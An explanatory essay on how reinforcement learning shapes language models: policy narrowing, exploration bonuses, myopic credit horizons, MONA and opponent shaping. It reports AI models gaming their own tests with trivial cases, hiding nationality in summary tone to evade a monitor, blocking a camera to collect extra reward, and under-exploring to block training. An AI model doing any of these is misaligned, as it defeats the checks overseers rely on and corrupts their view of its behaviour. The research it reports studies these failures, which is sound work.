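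Random sampling can explain why the policy narrowed even though the reward never favoured one valid route over another. Suppose two correct responses each start with a probability of 0.5, both earn 1, and the learner uses a step size of 1 with no baseline. If it draws the first, that response's probability rises to 0.73. On the next draw, the first response's lead in score either grows by 0.54, with probability 0.73, or falls by 1.46, with probability 0.27. The expected change is zero, so the updates don't tend to return the policy to an even split. The typical change also shrinks as one response approaches certainty, so the policy tends to stay there for a while. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that once only correct steps remain, the policy's distance from an even distribution never falls in expectation.

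Under GRPO, this drift would stop at perfect accuracy, because a group of all-correct responses produces no update. Before then, the score of the more probable of two correct responses still rises faster, as in the earlier example, where it rose three times as fast as the other's.

Random rewards are a further test because they contain no information about which response is better. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards could improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B when they trained it on only 100 mathematics problems. The same kind of training of OLMo 3, another open model, cut its accuracy on school mathematics from 86% to about 32%, while its entropy fell slightly. They conclude that training on a narrow set of prompts reinforces whatever the model already tends to do, whether right or wrong. On 10,000 varied prompts, however, entropy rose and abilities generally declined. A table of independent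 scores would not predict that rise, so drift towards a favourite response explains only part of what happens in a network.

### Q-learning as a comparison

Wang and colleagues also trained the same model with Q-learning, which treats the model's scores as estimates of future reward. It adjusts the score of each step to match the reward for that step plus the highest score available at the next one. Rewards came after every step, with 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for moving between unconnected points. Q-learning matched policy gradient on the training pairs and did significantly better on new pairs, and the model kept using several routes.

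The difference comes from what the scores represent. Under Q-learning, the score of every useful next step settles at 1, so they end up equally likely. A policy gradient score has no such target and can keep growing after the response is correct. But Q-learning's advantage depends on the rewards. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only complete valid routes, the scores of different next steps became indistinguishable and accuracy fell almost to zero. Their proof also assumes that the learner keeps trying every step, for example by sometimes acting at random.

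Q-learning is greedier than policy gradient in one respect, because its update is calculated as if the highest-scoring option will come next. It still preserves more diversity here, so the presence of a greedy choice in an update doesn't reliably predict how varied the resulting behaviour will be.

### What exploration bonuses recover

UCB's bonus depends on how often the learner has tried each arm, but counting is useless for a language model because two long responses are rarely identical. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, instead measure novelty from the model's internal activity. They average this activity over a response to get a list of numbers, h, and compute

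bonus = hᵀ × Σ⁻¹ × h

where Σ adds up the directions that appear among the responses to the same prompt, plus a small constant term. Suppose three responses have h = (1, 0), a fourth has h = (0, 1), and the constant term is 1. The three similar responses each get a bonus of 0.25 and the unusual one gets 0.5. If all four are wrong, ordinary GRPO learns nothing from them, but the bonus still moves probability towards the unusual approach.

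Tuyls and colleagues tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Ordinary GRPO fell below the starting model at large k, while training with the bonus preserved or improved the starting model's results. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the ordinary GRPO model did in 256. Its responses were less probable under the starting model, whereas GRPO's were more probable, which suggests that the bonus did more than prevent sharpening. Unlike UCB's bonus, this one compares a response only with others from the current batch, so the learner can earn it again for an approach it tried and abandoned earlier.

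Adding an exploration bonus doesn't always work. In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model for two passes over about 53,000 mathematics problems. The base model overtook the GRPO-trained model from as few as 32 attempts, and it also overtook a model trained with GRPO plus a separate bonus for unusual strategies. The researchers' own method scores a set of responses by multiplying the average reward by the share of distinct strategies, which another language model judges. Four responses with two correct answers and three strategies score 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, while four responses with three correct answers and one strategy score 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19.

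A wrong response can therefore gain probability if it brings a new strategy to a set that also contains right answers. Orney and colleagues report improvements of up to 20% in pass@k. The number of distinct successful strategies rose steadily during training, whereas under GRPO it began to fall after about 200 steps. The pass@k results are better evidence of useful diversity than these strategy counts, because the same language model labelled the strategies for both training and counting. Unlike the bonus of Tuyls and colleagues, the method provides no training signal when every response is wrong, because every set then scores zero.

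Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026), in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, change the prompts instead of the reward. During training they append one of five general instructions to some copies of each problem, such as a suggestion to look for symmetry. The model then learns to reproduce the successful responses without the instruction. The method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 by 5.0% relative to a strong GRPO variant. A 4-billion-parameter model showed no improvement, and before training, the instructions had not increased the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts. More varied responses seem to help training only when they include correct answers the model would otherwise be unlikely to find.

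### Which learner the training results fit

A strictly greedy learner would always give its most probable response, so it could never discover that a response with a probability of 3.5% gets a higher reward. A slow learner that explores would sometimes sample that response and gradually reinforce it, but would miss responses too rare to appear during training. The experiments differ in whether they distinguish these two kinds of learner.

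| Finding | Fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A response at 3.5% rises to 99.9% after a plateau (Clay and colleagues) | Slow explorer | A greedy learner would not have sampled it |
| Training finds routes missing from the original data (Wang and colleagues) | Slow explorer | Random sampling supplied the new routes |
| A response absent from 10,000 samples stays absent (Clay and colleagues) | Both | Neither learner receives evidence about it |
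| Base models win at large k (Yue and colleagues) | Both | Either learner can neglect rare solutions while reward rises |
| One route survives among equally good ones (Wang and colleagues) | Both | Greedy choice and random drift can each produce it |
| Bonuses preserve rare solutions (Tuyls and colleagues) | Both | A bonus directs either learner to neglected options |

None of these results requires a strictly greedy learner. The sharpening results suggest one, but Huang and colleagues' theorem on coverage collapse shows that an exploring policy can also lose good responses while its reward rises. In practice, greedy and exploring learners differ in whether more training would help, and the curves at large k are not enough to determine this. The experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, so they give little basis for estimating how much new behaviour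 models discover in the largest training runs.

### Whether the trained model explores when it acts

The clearest evidence of greedy behaviour comes from models whose parameters stay fixed while they play. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave bandit problems to Google's Gemma 2 models (2024). The prompt described a room of coloured buttons and listed the model's earlier choices and rewards, and the model chose a button at each of 50 steps. The model could learn only from the information in the prompt.

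With 10 arms, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model tried 40% of them on average, and the models with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried about 65%. With 20 arms, the largest models tried only 45%. The models stopped trying new arms after about 10 steps and mostly returned to the best one they had seen. When they didn't write out their reasoning before each choice, models of all three sizes tried only about 25% of 10 arms. Choosing at random would cover more than 99% of 10 arms in 50 steps. The Gemma models explored less than even the greedy learner in Barrett and Stone's teaching game, which tries every arm once before it settles.

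Greediness only partly explains the smallest model's failure. When Schmied and colleagues filled the prompt with repetitions of one action, the model copied that action up to 96% of the time regardless of reward. The largest model did so only 14% of the time and usually chose the highest-reward action it had seen. It stayed greedy even when it knew a better method. When asked to write out and apply the UCB algorithm, it identified the right arm in 87% of its calculations. Even after a correct calculation, it chose the best arm among those already tried 58% of the time and the arm that UCB recommended only 21% of the time.

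Low exploration is not always a mistake in such a short game. Trying each of 20 arms once uses 40% of the 50 steps, and the larger Gemma models had lower regret than UCB in that setting, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the step limit. The results for 10 arms are therefore better evidence of a weakness. They describe small and medium-sized models from 2024, so they are not an estimate of how current models explore.

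Reinforcement learning on the bandit problems increased exploration. After 10,000 updates, the smallest model tried fewer arms than before, but after 30,000 it tried 12% more. Adding a reward of 1 during training for each untried arm the model chose raised the share of arms tried from 50% to 70% and lowered regret further. The training credited each choice with the rewards that followed it, so it was not myopic within a game. A choice that revealed a good arm could therefore become more likely because of later successes, which would not happen if training used only immediate payoffs.

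Two further tests indicate that the weakness lies in gathering information. When Schmied and colleagues made the largest model try every arm at the start, it performed nearly as well as UCB, so it could use the evidence once it was available. They also fine-tuned the smallest model to imitate 32,000 games played by UCB, and its regret became comparable to UCB's. This supports the earlier example of a network trained on a UCB learner's choices.

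## Whether a myopic, fixed training rule produces a myopic, fixed model

The credit horizon is how far into the future training counts rewards in an action's favour, and a training rule with a short horizon is myopic. In their bandit training, Schmied and colleagues credited each choice with later rewards in the same game, but they could have counted only its own reward. A myopic rule may or may not produce a myopic network, because the training algorithm and the trained network are different things.

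### What a gradient step gives credit for

In a task with several steps, policy gradient training commonly scales the update for the action at step t by

credit = r(t) + γ × r(t+1) + γ² × r(t+2) + … until the episode ends

Here r is the reward at each step, and an episode is one self-contained run of the task, such as a game. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, an action gets credit only for its own reward. With γ = 1, it also gets full credit for every later reward in the episode, but none for rewards in the next episode.

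Suppose an action earns 1 now and lowers each of the next three rewards by 0.5. With a discount factor of γ = 1, its net effect on credit is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so training discourages it. With γ = 0, the effect is 1, so training encourages it. If the three losses fall in the next episode, training encourages the action whatever γ is.

When developers train a language model on mathematics problems, they usually treat the whole response as one episode and use the final score to update the probability of every token. Training can therefore make a token more likely because it helps with a later step of the argument, so this training is far-sighted within a response. It does not account for effects after the response ends. For example, a chatbot's answer today may change what the user asks tomorrow, and that question may end up in the training data, but the gradient step for today's answer does not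 include that effect.

### The argument from present cost

Filan (2025), interviewing David Lindner of Google DeepMind, stated the usual argument that myopic training should remove far-sighted behaviour, not merely fail to encourage it. If preparing for a later payoff slightly reduces reward now, training will push the model away from the preparation, whether or not the overseer recognises what the model is preparing for.

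The policy gradient formula for two actions with independent scores shows how strong this push is. Suppose the far-sighted action starts with probability 0.5 and the step size is 1.

| Present cost of the far-sighted action | Expected change in the score gap at the first step | Steps until its probability reaches 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | about 540 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | about 5,400 |
| 0 | 0 | never, except by chance |

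The last row shows the gap in the argument. Training removes far-sighted behaviour in proportion to how much it reduces reward within the credit horizon, and leaves it unchanged if it doesn't reduce reward there. A preparation can escape removal because it earns the same reward as ordinary work, or because the opportunity for it never comes up in training, as with a model that would act for the long term only in a situation it has not yet met.

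A model trained to weigh later rewards within an episode might also weigh rewards that come after the episode ends, particularly when one run of a task affects the next. Training should discourage this, since a model that sacrifices reward in the current episode for reward in the next one earns less in the current episode. But this holds only if training includes cases where the two rewards conflict.

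### A test for hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built very small problems to test whether supposedly myopic learners stay myopic. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. They call an incentive hidden if the learner does not act on it, even with ample capacity and training.

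One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move, which it cannot see.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises an agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round and one that always defects gets −0.5, so cooperating is better in the long run. Myopic training should still produce defection, so an agent that mostly cooperates fails the test.

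The other test uses supervised learning. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best forecast for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, forecasts of 0 give an expected squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for that one number reduces this to about 1.25. The gradient still pulls that prediction back towards 0, because the loss in each round contains only that round's error.

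Plain gradient learners nearly always passed both tests. In the dilemma, the learner was a policy gradient method with γ = 0, and its probability of defecting depended on a single parameter. This result supports the argument that myopic training discourages far-sighted acts when they reduce immediate reward, as they do in the dilemma.

An appendix defines a variant in which cooperating does not reduce the current reward. The reward then depends only on the previous move, so the expected policy gradient is zero. A policy that starts with a 0.9 probability of cooperating has no systematic tendency to move away from that probability, so it keeps a far-sighted habit that did not come from training.

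### How selection and averaging revealed the incentive

Developers often add an outer loop to training that compares several learners and keeps the best. Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and, after a set number of steps, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also varies settings such as the step size. With this loop, large populations often failed both tests, although the gradient steps were as myopic as before. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent selection.

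A longer time horizon explains part of this. If selection happens every ten steps, learners that have cooperated for ten steps are already receiving the benefits when they are compared. But populations also failed when selection happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues illustrate the reason with five agents that follow fixed policies and all cooperate for a reward of 0, until one switches to defection.

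1. The defector earns 0.5, the highest reward, so selection copies it over one of the others.
2. The copy inherits an environment where the last move was cooperation, so it earns 0.5. The original defector now follows its own defection and earns −0.5. Selection replaces the original with the copy, which changes nothing, since both defect.
3. Both defectors now follow a defection and earn −0.5, while the three cooperators still earn 0. Selection begins to replace defectors with cooperators.

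Defection pays only until its consequences arrive, and the comparison between agents picks them up even though each agent's score covers one round.

To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues tried algorithms that have only one of these features. When they replaced the outer selection with a policy gradient method that maximised reward over several steps, cooperation appeared, but only if the outer loop covered more than one step. They then dropped the outer loop and used Q-learning with γ = 0, which tracks the average reward of each action and plays the one with the higher average, except for a random move 10% of the time. This is the greedy bandit learner with a little exploration. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs.

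The running averages cause this failure. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, and the learner would defect. But a learner that has been cooperating mostly samples cooperation when its previous move was also cooperation, which earns 0. When it switches to defecting, the first defection earns 0.5 and each further one earns −0.5, so defection's average soon drops and the learner returns to cooperating. In the failing runs, both averages stayed around −0.07. In the others, the learner settled on defection, with averages of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

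To produce this failure, Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one artificial memory of a bad defection and fixed the starting state as cooperation. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. The case still matters because it shows a learner with no foresight acting against its immediate interest. The learner treats each action as if it had a fixed average reward, even though its own past moves keep changing those averages.

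The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner gets the benefit of its cooperation. In the unit tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain learners, though it still reached 20% with ten learners and selection at every step. With context swapping, no Q-learning run cooperated most of the time.

Context swapping did not work in a larger simulation of news recommendation. In this simulation, seeing an article raised a reader's interest in its topic, and readers used the service more when they liked what it showed them. Population-based training made a small network's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. It caused more shift than ordinary training only among learners with above 60% accuracy, and less among those below that level.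 Such shifts are built into the simulation, so it cannot show how large they are on real platforms. It does show that a developer who adds model selection to a myopic training run can lengthen the effective horizon without changing the loss.

### Myopic training on purpose

Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed using a short credit horizon as a safety measure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward in a way its designers would not want. They concentrate on hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later payoff. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training credits each action with

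its immediate reward + the overseer's approval

and with nothing that happens later. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing how things turn out. The agent can therefore learn plans that look good to the overseer in advance, but has no incentive to learn a plan whose only merit is a later reward the overseer did not foresee.

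Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments. In the first two, which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received the same rewards and differed only in the credit horizon.

In the programming task, the model first writes ten tests for a problem, and a second language model scores them for correctness. The first model then writes code and earns reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training reinforces the tests when the code later passes them, which favors easy tests. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less of the reward used in training but did better on high-quality held-out tests.

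In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application under a monitor that penalises any mention of nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicts the rewarded answer every time and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. With rewards of 1 and −1, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored above that limit while the monitor's penalties stayed near zero. It had learned to write gloomier summaries for applicants of some nationalities and to use that tone when deciding. Its score dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the stated nationality. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect it.

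The monitor's penalty for mentioning nationality did not drive the encoding. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still encoded it in the tone instead. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began. The short horizon determined whether a hack earned reward, but the model's initial habits affected which hack it found.

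The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes and collect two rewards of 1, minus a penalty of 0.01 for each extra move. A one-step horizon with good approval led to the intended behaviour, and longer horizons made the hack more likely. This environment also provides the best evidence that training can remove an existing far-sighted strategy. When Farquhar and colleagues started with a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA removed this behaviour in about as many steps as it needed to train a policy from scratch.

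### What approval has to do

The unlearning result fits the argument from present cost, because the approval in that run came from a policy that performs the task as intended, so a detour to block the camera immediately scored lower. Filan pressed Lindner on what happens when the undesired behavior does not score lower immediately. In the programming task, a trivial test can be correct, so if the first step were scored on correctness alone, easy tests and thorough tests would earn the same reward.

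Lindner agreed that in that case nothing would push the model away from easy tests, but he expected its initial habits to keep it from writing them. He also thought the actual grader had given slightly higher scores to thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not run the experiment with a grader that scored correctness alone. The programming result may therefore depend on a small, unintended penalty that easy tests received immediately, and we don't know how MONA would do without it.

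The approval must also be independent of outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the copy's success as the approval for the summary. The hack returned because the model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy. Training still optimized one step at a time, but the approval for that step now depended on the later reward.

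Filan raised another objection, which he credits to a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo. An overseer who judges a book's opening paragraph by imagining the finished book can imagine it wrongly and approve the first step of a plan to write propaganda. Myopic training would then reward long-range planning aimed at looking good to the overseer. MONA depends on a myopic rule producing far-sighted behaviour, since approval is meant to teach the agent useful plans, but its developers hope that the foresight comes from the overseer.

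Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent's objective gives it no incentive to control later states or rewards, but they note that this does not guarantee good behaviour. A model may have acquired a disposition elsewhere that leads it to reward hacks this training does not encourage. A shorter horizon also doesn't always mean worse long-term results. In one small decision problem they construct, an agent that looks one step ahead happens onto a path worth 91 in total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead chooses one worth −91. A myopic agent could stumble into the set-up for a hack in the same way.

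### The cost in performance, and later tests

MONA gives up reward almost by definition, because it does not optimise the total. Some of the lost reward would have come from hacks, and in the programming task losing it was an improvement. But MONA also rules out good strategies whose value no overseer can recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have found the move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts during its 2016 match and later proved brilliant. They prove that MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original reward if the overseer's approval equals the true value of the best policy, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the value of the expert's policy. Real overseers provide neither exactly, and the researchers advise against using MONA on today's systems, whose reward hacks developers can still detect and correct.

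Their attempt to extend the comparison to two competing agents was inconclusive. They expected agents with a long horizon to take turns winning a series of auctions at very low prices, and agents trained on one auction at a time to bid up to their limits. Both kinds bid up to their limits. The long-horizon agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding their limits in the size of the first bid, but none became stable.

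*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when the overseer is itself a trained model. It repeats the original result, in which ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and MONA in none, but those figures come from data the original team released, not a new run. In Heath's own pilot, simple classifiers supplied the approval. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack, so the pilot does not yet show whether MONA with learned approval still prevents hacking once an agent is competent.

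### A second way to learn

The assumption of a fixed rule has a similar weakness, because a network can also learn from its input while its weights are frozen, which is called in-context learning. For example, a language model given several examples of an invented task in its prompt may do the next one correctly.

One influential claim is that the inner rule, the one a frozen network follows, can itself be gradient descent. The simplest version of the claim is exact. Take a linear learner whose weights start at zero, and let it make one gradient step on examples with inputs x₁, x₂, … and answers y₁, y₂, …. Its prediction for a new input x is then

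step size × (y₁⟨x₁, x⟩ + y₂⟨x₂, x⟩ + …)

A transformer's attention layer compares the current position with earlier ones and adds up information from them, weighted by how well they match. Without the softmax that usually adjusts those weights, the layer can compute the sum that a gradient step adds to a linear model's prediction, with inner products as the weights and the scaled answers as the information. A single frozen layer can therefore give the same prediction as a learner that has just taken a gradient step, and a stack of layers can imitate several steps.

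The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The dispute is mostly about language models, which learn from ordinary text rather than tidy sets of regression problems. Other algorithms are also possible. Suppose the prompt gives the answer 1 for the input (1,0) and 0 for (1,1), then asks about (0,1).

| Inner algorithm | Weights | Prediction for (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
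| One gradient step of size 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0 |
| Two gradient steps of size 0.5 | (0.5, −0.25) | −0.25 |
| Bayesian estimate, with prior and noise variances of 1 | (0.4, −0.2) | −0.2 |
| Exact fit to both examples | (1, −1) | −1 |

One answer from the network could rule out the exact fit, but it would probably not separate two gradient steps from the Bayesian estimate, because those two give nearly the same answer. Nobody knows in advance how many steps or which prior a network might be using, so a researcher can often adjust several accounts until each matches the network's answers. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* describes the same difficulty for the Bayesian account.

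In the Gemma bandit experiments, the smallest model copied whichever action appeared most often in the prompt, while the largest mostly did not. Neither gradient descent on the rewards nor Bayesian updating would produce this copying. Training the smallest model to imitate UCB then changed how it responded to evidence. So the inner rule varies between models, and training can change it while the outer rule stays the same.

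Farquhar and colleagues cite Ngo's essay for the concern that a model may learn to optimise in context, which a short credit horizon does not directly prevent. Their experiments do not test this concern.

Knowing the training rule is not enough to predict how training will go. As the network learns, the features that each gradient step acts on change, and the network may lose plasticity. The model's behaviour also affects which data the rule receives. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that models trained to under-explore can prevent reinforcement learning from improving a capability.

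### Learners that shape other learners

If one learner knows that another follows the gradient, it can choose its own behaviour to influence the other's next step. This is opponent shaping, and it extends the teaching games to cases where the teacher is also learning and has its own interests. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced the method known as LOLA. An ordinary learner lowers its loss given the other's present parameters. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) sets out the update, a LOLA learner with parameters θ₁ instead lowers

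its own loss at (θ₁, θ₂ − step size × gradient of the other's loss)

where θ₂ stands for the other's parameters and the gradient is taken with respect to them. That gradient depends on θ₁, so the LOLA learner takes into account how its own parameters will alter the other's step. It assumes that the other is naive, meaning that it simply follows its own gradient.

A game in which each player chooses one number shows what this achieves. The first player chooses x and has the loss ½x² − y, which falls as y rises and increases as x moves away from zero. The second chooses y and has the loss ½(y − x)², which is smallest when y equals x. Both use a step size of 0.5.

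| | x | y | First player's loss | Second player's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both naive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First player uses LOLA | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Both use LOLA | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.031 |

A naive first player considers only the penalty on x, so it lowers x to 0. A LOLA first player predicts that y will move halfway towards x, so it holds x at 0.5, and the second player follows. Like the robot's teacher, it accepts an immediate penalty to influence what the other player learns.

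When both players use LOLA, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. The second player's update assumes that x will fall from 0.5 to 0.25 on the next step, so it sets y to 0.25 to match. The first player's update assumes that y will rise. Neither change happens, and neither player corrects its error, because the assumption is built into its update rule. Both do worse than when only the first player used LOLA.

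*COLA* (2022) describes this behaviour as "arrogant", since each LOLA learner's update assumes it can shape the other learner without adapting to being shaped. LOLA can also drive learners away from stable points where naive learners would settle, as it does from (0, 0) in the example. To address this, COLA makes the two learners' assumptions about each other consistent. *LOQA* (2024) mentions another fix, which blends LOLA with a more stable method that has strong convergence guarantees.

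Mutual shaping can lead to cooperation. In the original experiments, two LOLA learners playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma learned tit-for-tat, cooperating when the other cooperated and defecting when it defected, while pairs of naive learners defected. That result assumed exact knowledge of how each policy would perform. In a coin-collecting game, LOLA learners that had to estimate each other's parameters from behaviour still learned to cooperate, but less reliably. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* also considers whether someone could exploit a LOLA learner by predicting its more complicated update. Doing so brought no gain in the prisoner's dilemma, but it might in other games.

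*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes itself as the first investigation of its subject and reports that LLM agents can influence each other's learning through interaction alone. Its method, ShapeLLM, puts the interaction into structured prompts. The method is model-free, so the shaper must learn from experience how its partner responds instead of calculating the partner's next gradient step from a formula. This removes LOLA's explicit assumption of a naive partner, but what the shaper has learned may stop being true if the partner begins shaping too.
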